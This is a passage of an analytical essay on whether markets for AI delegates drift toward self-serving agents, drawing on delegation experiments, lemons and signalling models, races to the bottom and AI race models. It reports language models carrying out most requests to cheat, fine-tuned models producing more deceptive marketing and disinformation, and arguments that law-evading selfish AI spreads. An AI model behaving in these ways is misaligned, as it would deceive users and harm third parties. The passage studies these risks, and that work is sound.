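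The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, was already investigating about 2.9 million Teslas over 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. After drivers reported that the Mad Max profile exceeded speed limits, NHTSA said it was asking Tesla for more information and that the human driver was fully responsible for obeying traffic laws. But the 11 questions it sent that December, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), covered topics such as red lights, wrong-way driving, lane use and warnings to the driver. NHTSA asked how many miles Teslas had travelled with the system engaged, but not which profile they had used.

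Tesla counted 1.1 million subscriptions to the system at the end of 2025, including one-off purchases, according to The Driven's *Tesla FSD subscription data reveals over 1 million users* (2026). That was about one for every eight cars it had delivered. There appear to be no public figures on how many drivers use Mad Max or any other profile.

Such figures would need careful reading, because the profile that suits a self-interested driver best need not be the most aggressive one. A writer for Electrek (2026) keeps the car in Standard, finding Sloth and Chill too slow and Hurry too fast. The writer chose for personal convenience, consistent with premise 1, but picked a profile in the middle of the range. Reckless driving can also lead to a fine or an injury for the person in the car.

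Tesla also decides what drivers can choose from. Electrek's writer could set the car to exceed the speed limit by an exact amount, such as 10 km/h, until Tesla replaced that setting with the profiles. In a robotaxi, the operator normally decides how the car drives, so the passenger's preferences matter only indirectly. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), which alleges that Tesla's robotaxis speed in these zones and cites three video links as evidence.

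### Experiments in which delegation increased cooperation

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) found in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* that people program self-driving cars to cooperate more than they would if they drove themselves. The 1,225 volunteers faced a social dilemma on a computer, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). De Melo and colleagues explain that programming a car makes the immediate reward for selfishness less prominent. They also found signs of the same effect outside driving, and found that past experience influenced how people programmed their machines.

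People may not need a machine to treat others more fairly. In another experiment by de Melo, people were fairer when they acted through a machine, but they were just as fair when they only had to state in advance what they would do in each situation. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) review this work and add their own experiment in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*.

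The game is played in groups of six, and each player starts with 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player gives 0, 2 or 4 units to a common account. If the group gives at least 120 in total, everyone keeps what they have left. Otherwise, there is a 90% chance that everyone loses it. Some participants played in person. Others chose one of five agents to play all ten rounds, or set an agent's responses themselves.

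Eight of the 12 groups without agents reached the target, compared with 13 of the 15 groups that chose agents and seven of the eight that customised them. With so few groups, this difference could easily be due to chance. However, participants were less likely to pick the agent that always gave nothing, and more likely to pick the most generous one, than a model based on earlier human play had predicted.

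Choosing a generous agent in this game can be purely selfish. If the other five players give 100 units between them, a player who gives the missing 20 keeps 20 for certain. A player who gives nothing has only a 10% chance of keeping 40, worth 4 on average. Filling the gap is therefore the better choice, on average, whenever the gap is smaller than 36. Giving nothing is best if the others have already met the target, or if they give so little that one player cannot make up the rest. Premise 2 is therefore false in this game, and the choice of agents is weak evidence of whether people would accept a loss to spare others.

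### Experiments in which delegation increased selfishness or cheating

Fernández Domingos and colleagues also describe less encouraging results. People who designed agents for negotiation or trade made them more selfish than people tend to be when they deal with each other directly. In an experiment where principals chose a human agent to share out money, they tended to pick those who gave away the least. These tasks resemble bargaining through an AI delegate more than a game with a common target does.

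Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied how the form of an instruction affects cheating. Participants watched ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so honest reports paid 35 cents, while ten reported sixes paid 60. Some of the 597 participants reported the rolls themselves, and the others had a machine do it. The machine took instructions in one of three ways:

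| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Themselves | about 95% |
| Machine, with a stated report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Machine, trained on one of three sets of examples | about 50% |
| Machine, with a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second experiment let participants choose whether to delegate, and the figures for those who did were very similar. Köbis and colleagues suggest that people avoid seeing themselves as dishonest, and that a vague goal lets them get a false report without asking for one.

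When participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating, and they requested no more of it from machines than from people. In this die-roll task and a later tax task, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating, although refusing cost them money. Four language models from 2023 and 2024 carried out about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and 60% in the tax task. Principals who are no more selfish than before can therefore still end up with more self-serving delegates when they use machines, because a person who disliked the request might have refused.

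The closest test of premise 1 was a supplementary experiment in which principals chose an agent after seeing its past reports. They preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine. Köbis and colleagues report that principals were more likely to pick a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

### Why the results differ

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) still lists whether delegating to AI makes people more or less cooperative and honest as an open question. Timing alone cannot explain the conflicting results, because principals in both kinds of experiment gave their instructions in advance. In the experiments by de Melo and colleagues, planning ahead seems to have weakened the temptation to act selfishly. But in the die-roll task, even participants who had to spell out every false report in their instructions cheated more than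 those who reported for themselves.

The experiments also differ in who is harmed. A selfish choice in a social dilemma harms the other players, and in the game with a common target it can ruin the principal too, while a false die roll only costs the researchers a few cents.

Cheating also doesn't imply a low λ, because experiments on cheating measure whether people will break a rule for gain, not whether they will give up a gain to spare others a larger loss. In the tax experiment, principals wanted machines to declare 82.9% of their income on average and human agents 85.0%. The Red Cross received 35% of declared income, so hiding a dollar gained the principal 35 cents and cost the charity 35 cents. A delegate with λ = 0.5 would value this at 0.35 − 0.5 × 0.35 = 0.175 and hide the dollar, unless it also had a rule against lying.

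The form of the instruction may matter most for real products. Tesla's old speed setting resembled the interface where participants stated each report, because the driver had to enter how far over the limit the car would go. A profile called Hurry is more like the dial, because the driver asks for a result and leaves the details to the car. If the die-roll results carry over to driving, the change would make it easier to ask for speeding, but nobody has tested this.

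Many people may also prefer not to delegate at all. In two of the experiments by Köbis and colleagues, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, and most participants in the game with a common target said the same. The tasks were short and the sums small, so this preference may not hold when an agent would save hours of work.

### From a gap in preferences to a collapse

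The car surveys are good evidence that people endorse different cars for everyone than they want for themselves, but much weaker evidence that the market for casualty-minimising cars would collapse. Participants in the fourth survey still gave a third of their points to the program that might kill them, and a median doesn't show how many people would choose each car if both were for sale. Even if a large majority chose self-protective cars, some casualty-minimising ones would remain on the road.

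Five of the surveys also did not measure how a buyer would respond to other buyers' choices, which determines whether departures set off further departures. The sixth gives weak evidence on this, because it involved a rule guaranteeing that everyone else's self-driving car would minimise casualties. In an assurance game, that guarantee should make people more willing to have such a car themselves, but the median likelihood of buying one fell by 38 points, which fits a prisoner's dilemma better. However, participants could avoid the regulated car by not buying a self-driving car at all, an option the ten principals do not have.

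To observe unraveling, researchers would need to follow the same market over time and see whether drivers switch to more aggressive settings as the cars around them become more aggressive. Tesla could look for this in its records of driving profiles, although drivers who switched might only be keeping up with traffic.

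## Hidden dispositions and the market for lemons

A Tesla driver knows whether the car is in Chill or Mad Max mode, but people in the cars around it do not. Delegates that bargain by text can reveal even less, since a ruthless one can write as politely as a considerate one. Premise 3 is most likely to hold in such markets, because nobody can treat a principal differently for a choice they cannot see. In Akerlof's model of used cars, the best-known account of how hidden quality affects a market, bad cars drive out good ones. The model applies better to agents that may fail their own principals than to agents that may harm other people.

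### Akerlof's used cars

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, considers owners who know how good their cars are and buyers who do not. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. Suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a car of quality q is worth q to its owner and 1.5q to a buyer. (Akerlof's scale runs from 0 to 2, but the result is the same.) Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so every car would be sold if buyers could see quality.

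Since buyers cannot tell the cars apart, all cars sell at one price, and owners sell only if that price is at least what the car is worth to them. At a price of 100 every owner sells, but the average car is worth only 75 to a buyer. If the price drops to 75, the owners of the best quarter keep their cars, and the average value of the cars still for sale falls.

| Price | Qualities on offer | Average quality | Worth to a buyer |
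|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 to 100 | 50 | 75 |
| 75 | 0 to 75 | 37.5 | 56.3 |
| 56.3 | 0 to 56.3 | 28.1 | 42.2 |
| 42.2 | 0 to 42.2 | 21.1 | 31.6 |

At any price, the cars on offer are worth only three quarters of that price to buyers, so nobody trades, and an average gain of 25 per car is lost. Akerlof concludes that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest business it drives out of existence, as well as what cheated buyers lose.

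This is unraveling in the strict sense, because each car withdrawn lowers the price, which gives the owner of the best remaining car a reason to keep it.

### When lemons markets survive

The collapse depends on how much more buyers value the cars than their owners do. If buyers valued each car at twice its worth to the owner, the average car offered at a price of 100 would be worth 100 to them, and every car would sell.

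A minimum standard can also limit or prevent an unraveling that would otherwise be complete. If an inspection keeps cars below quality a off the market, the cars on offer at price p have an average quality of (a + p)/2 and are worth 0.75(a + p) to buyers. The price stops falling when this value equals p, which happens at p = 3a. With a minimum of 20, the price falls from 100 only to 60, and half of the permitted cars sell. With a minimum of 34, all of them sell.

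Akerlof lists several institutions that help buyers cope with hidden quality. Guarantees move the risk to the seller. Brand names let disappointed customers retaliate by not buying again. Restaurant chains also act as brands, and in America they cluster along highways between cities, where few customers know the local alternatives. Licences set minimum standards for doctors, lawyers and barbers.

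Personal knowledge helps too, but it is hard to pass on. Village moneylenders in India charged 15% to 50% interest while big city banks charged their best customers 6% to 10%. Anyone who borrowed from a bank to lend at lower rates than the moneylender would have attracted the borrowers the moneylender knew to avoid.

Later theorists changed the model's assumptions. Jae-Cheol Kim (1985) let people choose whether to be buyers or sellers, and found that traded cars need not be the worst. In a model by Brendan Daley and Brett Green (2012), news about quality arrives over time and good products eventually sell, but waiting for news delays trade.

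The evidence for the lemons problem is mixed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), which awarded Akerlof a share of that year's economics prize, noted that researchers had used such models to explain many institutions, especially types of contract. This is evidence of the problem only if the institutions exist because of hidden quality. Akerlof's own figures come from a 1956 survey in which 63% of Americans aged 45 to 54 had hospital insurance, compared with 31% of those over 65. He suggests that insurers were wary of older applicants because people who expect to be ill are the most eager to buy insurance. But many Americans had insurance through an employer, so retirement could explain part of the drop.

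Harvard University's health plans are a clearer example of a chain. In the mid-1990s Harvard stopped giving larger subsidies to the more expensive plans. According to David Cutler and Sarah Reber (1998), younger and healthier employees left the most generous plan, its premium rose, more people left, and Harvard dropped the plan within about three years.

Used vehicles fit the theory less well. Eric Bond (1982) found that pickup trucks bought second-hand needed no more maintenance than trucks of similar age and mileage that had never changed hands. George Hoffer and Michael Pratt (1987) described economists as divided on whether used vehicles are a lemons market. They also found that laws requiring sellers to reveal known defects, such as Wisconsin's, had not made used vehicles noticeably better than those in neighbouring states. Mechanics and dealers' reputations may keep good trucks on the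 market, so Bond's result doesn't show that hidden quality is harmless.

### Agents whose own buyers cannot judge them

People who buy an AI agent may be unable to tell whether it is loyal and careful. Even after trading ended, participants in Project Deal rated deals made by a weaker model as fair as those made by a stronger one. If careful agents cost more to run because they check their work, and buyers pay only for average care, suppliers of the most careful agents lose money. They withdraw those agents or keep them for customers who can test them. As in Akerlof's used-car market, the average then falls, and suppliers of the next most careful agents do the same.

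The unraveling requires suppliers whose agents already differ. If a supplier can still decide how much care to build in, and its buyers will never notice, it does best to skimp whatever its competitors do. But buyers do discover some failures, as did the Muse user whose agent gave out his home address. Guarantees and brand names can therefore work here much as they do for cars.

A lemons market of this kind could leave principals with agents that do not serve them, rather than the loyal but harmful agents that the unraveling argument predicts. Hidden quality also weakens premise 1, because principals who cannot tell how an agent treats other people cannot choose it for being ruthless. Principals who would pay extra for a considerate agent cannot be sure of getting one either, so suppliers of considerate agents may be among those that withdraw.

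### Delegates whose counterparts cannot judge them

The unraveling argument requires only the other side of a deal to be unaware of a delegate's disposition. Principals may know exactly what kind of delegate they have chosen, but the people they deal with can judge it only by how delegates behave on average. If many delegates are self-serving, everyone shares less information and insists on more checks.

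The ten-principal example can represent this if the loss of 1 that each self-serving delegate imposes on every other principal is treated as the cost of this extra caution. Because nobody can tell which delegates to suspect, suspicion lowers the payoffs from both kinds equally, and the gain from switching to a self-serving delegate stays at 3. A cooperative delegate earns no better terms, so its principal has no financial reason to pay for it. Switching is the better choice however many others have switched, so the result doesn't depend on one switch leading to the next.

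A chain of exits can occur if principals differ and some can leave the market. Suppose that five of ten principals always send self-serving delegates. The other five refuse to do so on principle, but they can either send a cooperative delegate or deal in person. Dealing in person is worth 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 to them, respectively. Sending a cooperative delegate is worth 12 times the fraction of delegates that are cooperative.

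| Cooperative delegates | Payoff from a cooperative delegate | Best alternative among their principals |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 6.0 | 7 |
| 4 of 9 | 5.3 | 6 |
| 3 of 8 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 2 of 7 | 3.4 | 4 |
| 1 of 6 | 2.0 | 3 |

At every step, the principal with the best alternative stops using a delegate, until only self-serving delegates remain. The considerate principals have left, as the owners of good cars left the used-car market, but nobody has switched to a more selfish delegate.

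### Imperfect signs of honesty

People can sometimes guess a disposition better than chance, but not with certainty. *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function* (Frank, 1987) starts with the example of blushing. A blush may expose a lie, but being known to blush is a great advantage where trust matters.

鵜野 gives a numerical example of Frank's model. Two people can enter a joint venture in which neither can watch the other. Two honest partners get 3 each, and two cheats get 2 each. If a cheat is paired with an honest partner, the cheat gets 4 and the partner gets 1. They can instead choose a limited venture, in which each can watch the other and both get 2 for certain. An honest person therefore enters the joint venture only with someone who is at least 50% likely to be honest.

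Everyone gives off a signal, such as a tone of voice, and pairs up with someone whose signal is about as high. Cheats' signals range from 0 to 4 and honest people's from 1 to 5, and most fall near the middle of their range. About 14% of honest people have a signal above 4, which no cheat can imitate.

When honest people are very rare, only 14% of them trust one another. Those 14% get a payoff of 3 and everybody else gets 2, so honest people average 2.14 and cheats 2. When nearly everyone is honest, people trust anybody with a signal above 1. Honest people then get 3, but cheats average 3.7, because 86% of them have a signal high enough to be trusted. Each type does better when it is rare, so the population settles at a mixture of the two, as in the game of chicken. In a version where reading a signal costs 0.25, the stable share of honest people is between 48% and 62.5%. If more than 87.5%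 were honest, nobody would read signals.

When honest people are rare, their advantage depends on signals that cheats cannot imitate. Suppose cheats can show any signal, and even the best one is only 20 times as common among honest people as among cheats. If fewer than 1 person in 21 is honest, someone with the best signal is still more likely to be a cheat. Everyone then plays safe and gets 2, and even a tiny disadvantage to being honest would make honest people die out. Joseph Harrington published a comment on Frank's model in 1989, and Frank (1989) replied.

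Delegates that communicate in text are closer to this less hopeful version, because a self-serving one can write any sentence that a cooperative one can. Better detection may also lead to better disguise. *Mindreading and Manipulation in an Ecology of Prisoner's Dilemma Games* describes a possible arms race between reading others' intentions and manipulating them, in which either ability could get ahead. It cites Frank's 1988 argument that scrutiny should increase with the loss from meeting a cheat.

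The philosopher David Gauthier made a related case in *Morals by Agreement* (1986). He thought people's dispositions are translucent, neither fully visible nor fully hidden. A "constrained maximiser" cooperates with anyone who seems likely to do the same, while a "straightforward maximiser" cheats whenever it pays. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers, p the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and q the chance that one of them falls for a straightforward maximiser. With the payoffs from Frank's model, the averages are:

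- constrained: 2 + rp − (1 − r)q
- straightforward: 2 + 2rq

Constraint is therefore the better strategy if p/q is greater than (1 + r)/r. When half the population is constrained, its constrained members must recognise each other more than three times as often as they are fooled by a cheat. When a tenth is constrained, they must do so more than eleven times as often.

Gauthier's condition creates a tipping point if people's accuracy stays the same. If p is four times q, constrained people do better than others once they make up more than a third of the population, and constraint spreads from there. Frank's model produces a stable mixture instead, because people become less careful as honesty spreads. For AI delegates, the outcome would depend largely on whether principals relax their checks once most delegates on the market seem considerate.

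*Translucent Players* (2016) analyses what happens when others can see a player's plan rather than a lasting disposition. If a player who was going to cooperate decides to defect, another player notices with probability α and defects too. With the same payoffs, defecting brings 4(1 − α) + 2α on average, which is less than the 3 from cooperating if α is above one half.

In *Observations on Cooperation* (2020), always defecting is an equilibrium whatever strangers can observe about each other's past. Cooperation can also be an equilibrium if they can observe past conflicts, or what both sides did in past encounters, but only in mild prisoner's dilemmas, where the temptation to defect is small enough. A dilemma is mild if g is less than (l + 1)/2, where g is the extra gain from exploiting a cooperator and l is the extra loss from being exploited, both as multiples of the benefit of mutual cooperation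 over mutual defection. Conitzer's parking game meets this condition, with g = 0.5 and l = 1.5, but the payoffs in Ao and Wu's example don't, with g = 1 and l = 0.5.

A readiness to retaliate can help as well, even if others see it only imperfectly. In *Equilibrium Vengeance*, Friedman and Singh (2006) find two possible long-run outcomes in a simple social dilemma. Either vengeful people die out and nobody achieves mutual gains, or vengeful and forgiving people coexist and both benefit.

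### Proof instead of signs

Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 articles that when sellers can prove quality, unraveling can instead lead them to reveal it. Suppose every owner of the same cars has to sell and can prove a car's quality for free. If nobody offers proof, buyers pay 75, so any owner whose car is better than 50 gains by proving it. The remaining cars average 25 and sell for 37.5, so owners of cars better than 25 offer proof next. In the end, only the owner of the worst car has nothing to gain from proof, and buyers assume that any car without proof is the worst.

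A cost of proof stops this chain early. If proof costs 15 and owners may keep their cars, an owner gains from proving quality and selling only if 1.5q − 15 is more than q, so q must be above 30. Cars with quality below 30 still face the lemons problem and do not sell. Silence also reveals little unless buyers know that sellers could have offered proof.

Proving that a delegate is considerate may not help its principal, because counterparts do not all respond well to considerate delegates, whereas all buyers prefer a better car. In a game of chicken, a principal gains by proving that its delegate will not back down, so full disclosure could favour self-serving delegates. In a prisoner's dilemma, counterparts can exploit a delegate that is proven to always cooperate, so it is much more useful to prove that the delegate cooperates only with those that offer the same proof.

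### Verifiable restraint in pricing agents

In *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, Xie (2026) studies how proof could affect dealings between a seller's agent and a buyer's agent. The seller can let its agent charge whatever earns the most, or restrict it to a lower price that more buyers will accept. The buyer can tell its agent to accept modest gains, or to insist on a large share of the value. Both choose these instructions before the agents meet and cannot easily override them later.

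In Xie's numerical example, restraint loses out only when it can't be verified. The item is worth 3 with 30% probability and 1 otherwise, and the buyer's agent insists on either 5% or 25% of the value. If the seller can't prove that its agent is restrained, the only equilibrium is an unrestricted seller's agent and a buyer's agent that insists on 25%. If the seller can prove it, the only equilibrium is a restrained seller's agent and a buyer's agent that insists on 5%. The seller's payoff rises from about 0.85 to 1.10, so it would pay up to 0.24 for the proof.

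This depends on an assumption about future business. Restraint protects the seller's relationship with the buyer, and Xie assumes that the seller gets only 20% of this benefit without proof and all of it with proof. Restraint becomes the better choice once the seller gets about 69% of the benefit. The example shows that proof can change both sides' instructions, but not how often it would. Buyers who never expect to meet the seller again would provide much less of this benefit.

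Proof also fails to resolve some disagreements. Suppose both principals want the buyer to get 20% of the value. The seller's agent estimates the value at 100 and asks for 80. The buyer's agent estimates it at 90 and will pay at most 72. They don't reach a deal, even though both follow the same fair rule and could prove it. Evidence for the seller's estimate might help, but proving that an agent followed its instructions doesn't show that its estimate was right or that the instructions covered everything its principal wanted.

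Sellers may provide too little proof, because they pay for it while buyers save the trouble of checking. They may also provide too much proof that their high estimates are sincere, because it can persuade a buyer's agent to accept a higher price.

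## Race-to-the-bottom models and selection among suppliers

Premise 5 is that suppliers offer the delegates principals want and no rule stops them. Davidson and MacAskill would like the leading AI companies not to sell self-serving delegates, but a supplier that refuses to sell them may lose customers to one that does. Fear of that loss could lead every supplier to sell them, even if all would prefer a market where none did. Lawyers and economists call this a race to the bottom, and they have long disagreed about when it happens.

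### Company law

The best-known dispute about races to the bottom concerns US company law. A US company can choose which state's law governs relations between its managers and shareholders, wherever it does business, and it pays that state fees. In January 1973, 606 of the 1,505 companies on the New York Stock Exchange had chosen Delaware. William Cary, a law professor and former head of the US securities regulator, argued in 1974 that Delaware attracted them with lax rules for managers, who in practice choose the state. *The Race to the Middle* (2025) quotes his description of a "race for the bottom, with Delaware in the lead". Cary wanted Congress to set minimum standards for every state.

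Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that competition between states gives shareholders the law they want, a position that Ahdieh (2012) sums up as a "race to the top". According to the Cato Institute, companies compete for investors' money, which pressures managers to choose laws that restrain them. If investors expect managers to take $5 a share, they will pay $5 less per share, so the company will raise less money.

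Cary and Winter both assumed that states cater to whoever chooses the law, but they disagreed about whether shareholders' losses also hurt the managers who choose it. The evidence has not settled this. Robert Daines (2001) found that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian (2004) found that the difference had disappeared by the late 1990s. States may not compete much either, since most companies outside Delaware have stayed with the law of the state where they have their headquarters.

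### Pollution standards

In 1988 the economists Wallace Oates and Robert Schwab asked whether local governments that compete for industry set their environmental standards too low. In their basic model, a laxer standard attracts investment and raises wages but makes the air dirtier. The residents who vote on the standard both earn the wages and breathe the air, so they choose the efficient standard even when local governments compete hard. The standard can be inefficient if the local government cares mainly about its own revenue, or if wage earners outvote residents who breathe the dirtier air but earn no wages.

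The law professor Richard Revesz used this reasoning in 1992 to argue that competition between states does not by itself justify national pollution standards. He added that states prevented from competing on pollution could compete on something else, such as taxes or worker safety. But he accepted that pollution crossing state borders is a good reason for national rules.

Suppose a factory would bring a town wages worth 10 and do damage worth 14. If all the damage stays in the town, the residents turn the factory away. If half of it spreads to a neighbouring town, they bear only 7 and accept. The neighbours face the same choice, and accepting a factory leaves them 3 better off whatever the first town does. When both accept, each town gains 10 and suffers 14. Competition has lowered the standard because part of the damage from each factory fell on people who had no say in whether to accept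 it.

### Suppliers of delegates

A principal who buys a disloyal or careless delegate can switch to another supplier, but the strangers a delegate harms have no say in which one the principal buys. Competition between suppliers may therefore make delegates more loyal to their principals but less considerate of strangers.

Buyers in a race to the bottom may know exactly what they are getting, unlike buyers in Akerlof's lemons market. Proof that a delegate is ruthless could even help sell it.

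The dominance argument about the ten principals explains why they would want self-serving delegates, but not why anyone would supply them. Suppose suppliers earn 1 from each principal, and selling self-serving delegates costs a supplier 6 in lawsuits and lost reputation. Two suppliers of cooperative delegates earn 5 each. If one switches to selling self-serving delegates, it wins all ten customers but keeps 10 − 6 = 4, so neither switches. With five suppliers, each earns only 2, so one of them gains by switching and earning 4. No other supplier follows, because the two would split the customers and each lose 1. If changing supplier is easy, one supplier of self-serving delegates is enough to provide them to every principal.

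### Teams that trade safety for speed

The number of competitors also matters in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

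Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. The extra risk is x, but it matters only if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n when there are n teams. The two effects balance at

s = µ/(en),

or at full safety if this is more than 1. With more teams, each is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the risk it would create by winning.

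The next table shows the probability of a disaster when e is 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| What teams know | µ = 2, two teams | µ = 2, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

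More teams usually mean more risk, except when teams know only their own capability and capability matters far more than cutting corners, as at µ = 10. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and the winner among five teams is less likely to be weak than the winner among two.

Knowing more about rivals' capabilities also tends to increase the risk, because a leading team that sees a close rival cuts its safety to stay ahead. When enmity is low and capability matters little, however, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) finds that the danger of this knowledge depends on small leads deciding the race. If luck plays a larger part, the knowledge often reduces risk, because teams that discover they are far apart compete less.

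Suppliers of delegates may have less reason for restraint than these teams. In the model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, including the one that caused it, whereas a supplier whose delegates exploit strangers may lose nothing. But suppliers can share a market for years, so a small lead is less decisive than in a race for a single prize.

### Selection and domestication

Standards can also fall without any supplier deciding to lower them. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that competition will favour selfish AI even if nobody sets out to build it. Hendrycks starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI agents meet all three, since they have different goals and abilities, developers base new versions on old ones,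 and users adopt some agents more than others.

Hendrycks compares an agent told not to break the law with one told not to get caught breaking it. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when that is profitable and unlikely to be detected. He therefore expects it to perform better and spread. But having more options is not always an advantage. In Xie's example of pricing agents, a buyer who could verify that a seller's agent was restrained gave it better terms. Hendrycks's reasoning is most convincing where outsiders can't verify an agent's constraints.

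He also uses "selfish" for behaviour that helps an AI spread, even at its user's expense. An agent might spread because it is useful, because it only seems useful, or because it is hard to switch off. The unraveling argument is about delegates that spread because they really serve their principals.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich reply that dog breeding also meets Lewontin's conditions, yet it has produced many meek and obedient animals because breeders kept aggressive ones from reproducing. The outcome depends on who does the selecting and what they select for. Developers decide which AI systems to release, and they can reject those that work against human interests. Competition need not prevent this. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because of regulation.

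A plane crash harms the passengers, so safety is part of what they pay for. Boudry and Friederich's other example, nuclear power, is closer to the case of AI delegates because an accident can harm people who never bought the electricity. Nuclear power has also become safer, but customers' choices can explain less of that improvement, and regulation probably explains more.

Boudry and Friederich also point out that breeders selected some fighting dogs for viciousness towards people other than their owners, and that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". A self-serving delegate is like one of these dogs. Buyers with foresight may avoid AI that would turn on them, but their caution does not protect the strangers their delegates deal with. The comparison with domestication is therefore a better answer to Hendrycks than to the unraveling argument.

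Breeders can select only for traits they can observe. Before modern genetics, some of their crops unexpectedly turned poisonous. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI models are similarly opaque to the engineers who build them, but doubt this opacity alone would favour selfishness.

### How well buyers need to see

In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) show that opacity can matter a great deal. In their model, firms buy machines, supply them with electricity and sell what they produce. A machine's software determines how many copies of itself it makes before it starts producing goods for people. An efficient machine makes one copy, just enough to replace itself. Occasionally, a copying error produces a variant that makes slightly more copies.

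If buyers can read the software, the market can keep out variants that make too many copies of themselves, because firms have no reason to give machines nobody will pay for enough electricity to multiply. This depends on differences in price. If every machine cost the same, firms would run the variants as readily as the rest. If buyers cannot tell machines apart at all, the variants multiply, and the only stable outcome is an economy that makes nothing except machines.

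Ely and Szentes prove that the outcome is equally bad if buyers can measure the number of copies very precisely but not perfectly. Suppose the measurement can be off by up to 0.1 in either direction, and larger errors are steadily rarer. A variant that makes 1.05 copies then gives itself away 12.5% of the time, and one that makes 1.01 copies only 0.5% of the time. If buyers scrap all the copies made by any machine that gives itself away, the average number of surviving copies is

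- 1.05 × 0.875 = 0.92 for the first variant, which dies out, and
- 1.01 × 0.995 = 1.005 for the second, which gradually takes over.

The proof works only if the largest errors are very rare. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, the second variant would average only 1.01 × 0.95 = 0.96 surviving copies and die out too. The model also leaves out developers who inspect old software again or write new software from scratch, which is how Boudry and Friederich expect people to stay in control.

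The variants in this model cheat their own buyers, who get fewer goods to sell. Transparency works because buyers will not pay for a machine once they see this loss. But a principal who sees that a delegate harms strangers has no such reason to pay less for it. Transparency would make a considerate delegate more valuable only if the strangers could also see its disposition and offered it better terms.

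### Training models on what sells

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether training AI models to win over an audience makes them less honest. In the abstract of the paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, El and Zou report these pairs of results:

- 6.3% more sales, with 14.0% more deceptive marketing
- 4.9% more votes, with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric
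- 7.5% more engagement on social media, with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour

For the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for each of 1,024 real products. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different life stories, who read both pitches and chose one. El and Zou trained the first model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict what the customers thought of the pitches. The other two tasks used news articles and candidates' biographies in the same way. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful throughout.

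El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and compared each head-to-head with its untrained version on new material. The "6.3% more sales" means the trained model won 56.3% of these comparisons instead of half. GPT-4o then checked the texts for false claims and other problems. The headline figures for sales and elections combine different training runs. In the election task, for example, the gain in votes comes from Llama, while the increases in disinformation and populism come from Qwen. The next table reports each model's results separately and uses only the second version of the training.

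| Task and model | Contests won by the trained model | Texts with false claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

False claims increased in five of the six cases, but not always where the model gained most. The 14.0% increase in Llama's false sales claims, reported in the abstract, could be noise, because three rounds of checking its untrained pitches gave rates from 1.8% to 2.5%. When El and Zou described the customers by age, income and education instead of by life story, Llama's false claims in sales rose more clearly, from 2.4% to 3.6%. But with this type of description, disinformation in elections did not increase on average,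 and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

False claims can explain only a small part of the extra sales. In the table, Llama's win rate is 5.9 percentage points above half, but an additional 0.3% of its pitches contained false claims. Even if each of those additional pitches had turned a certain loss into a certain win, they would account for 0.3 of the 5.9 points. Unless GPT-4o missed many false claims, a supplier could filter them out and keep most of the gain.

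To check the simulation, real people made 925 choices. They preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 56.2% of them, close to its result with simulated customers. But neither kind of customer received the product, so nobody could discover a false claim and return the goods or warn others. The experiment also had no rival suppliers. It supports the narrower point that a supplier can unintentionally end up with a less honest model by training it on what customers prefer.

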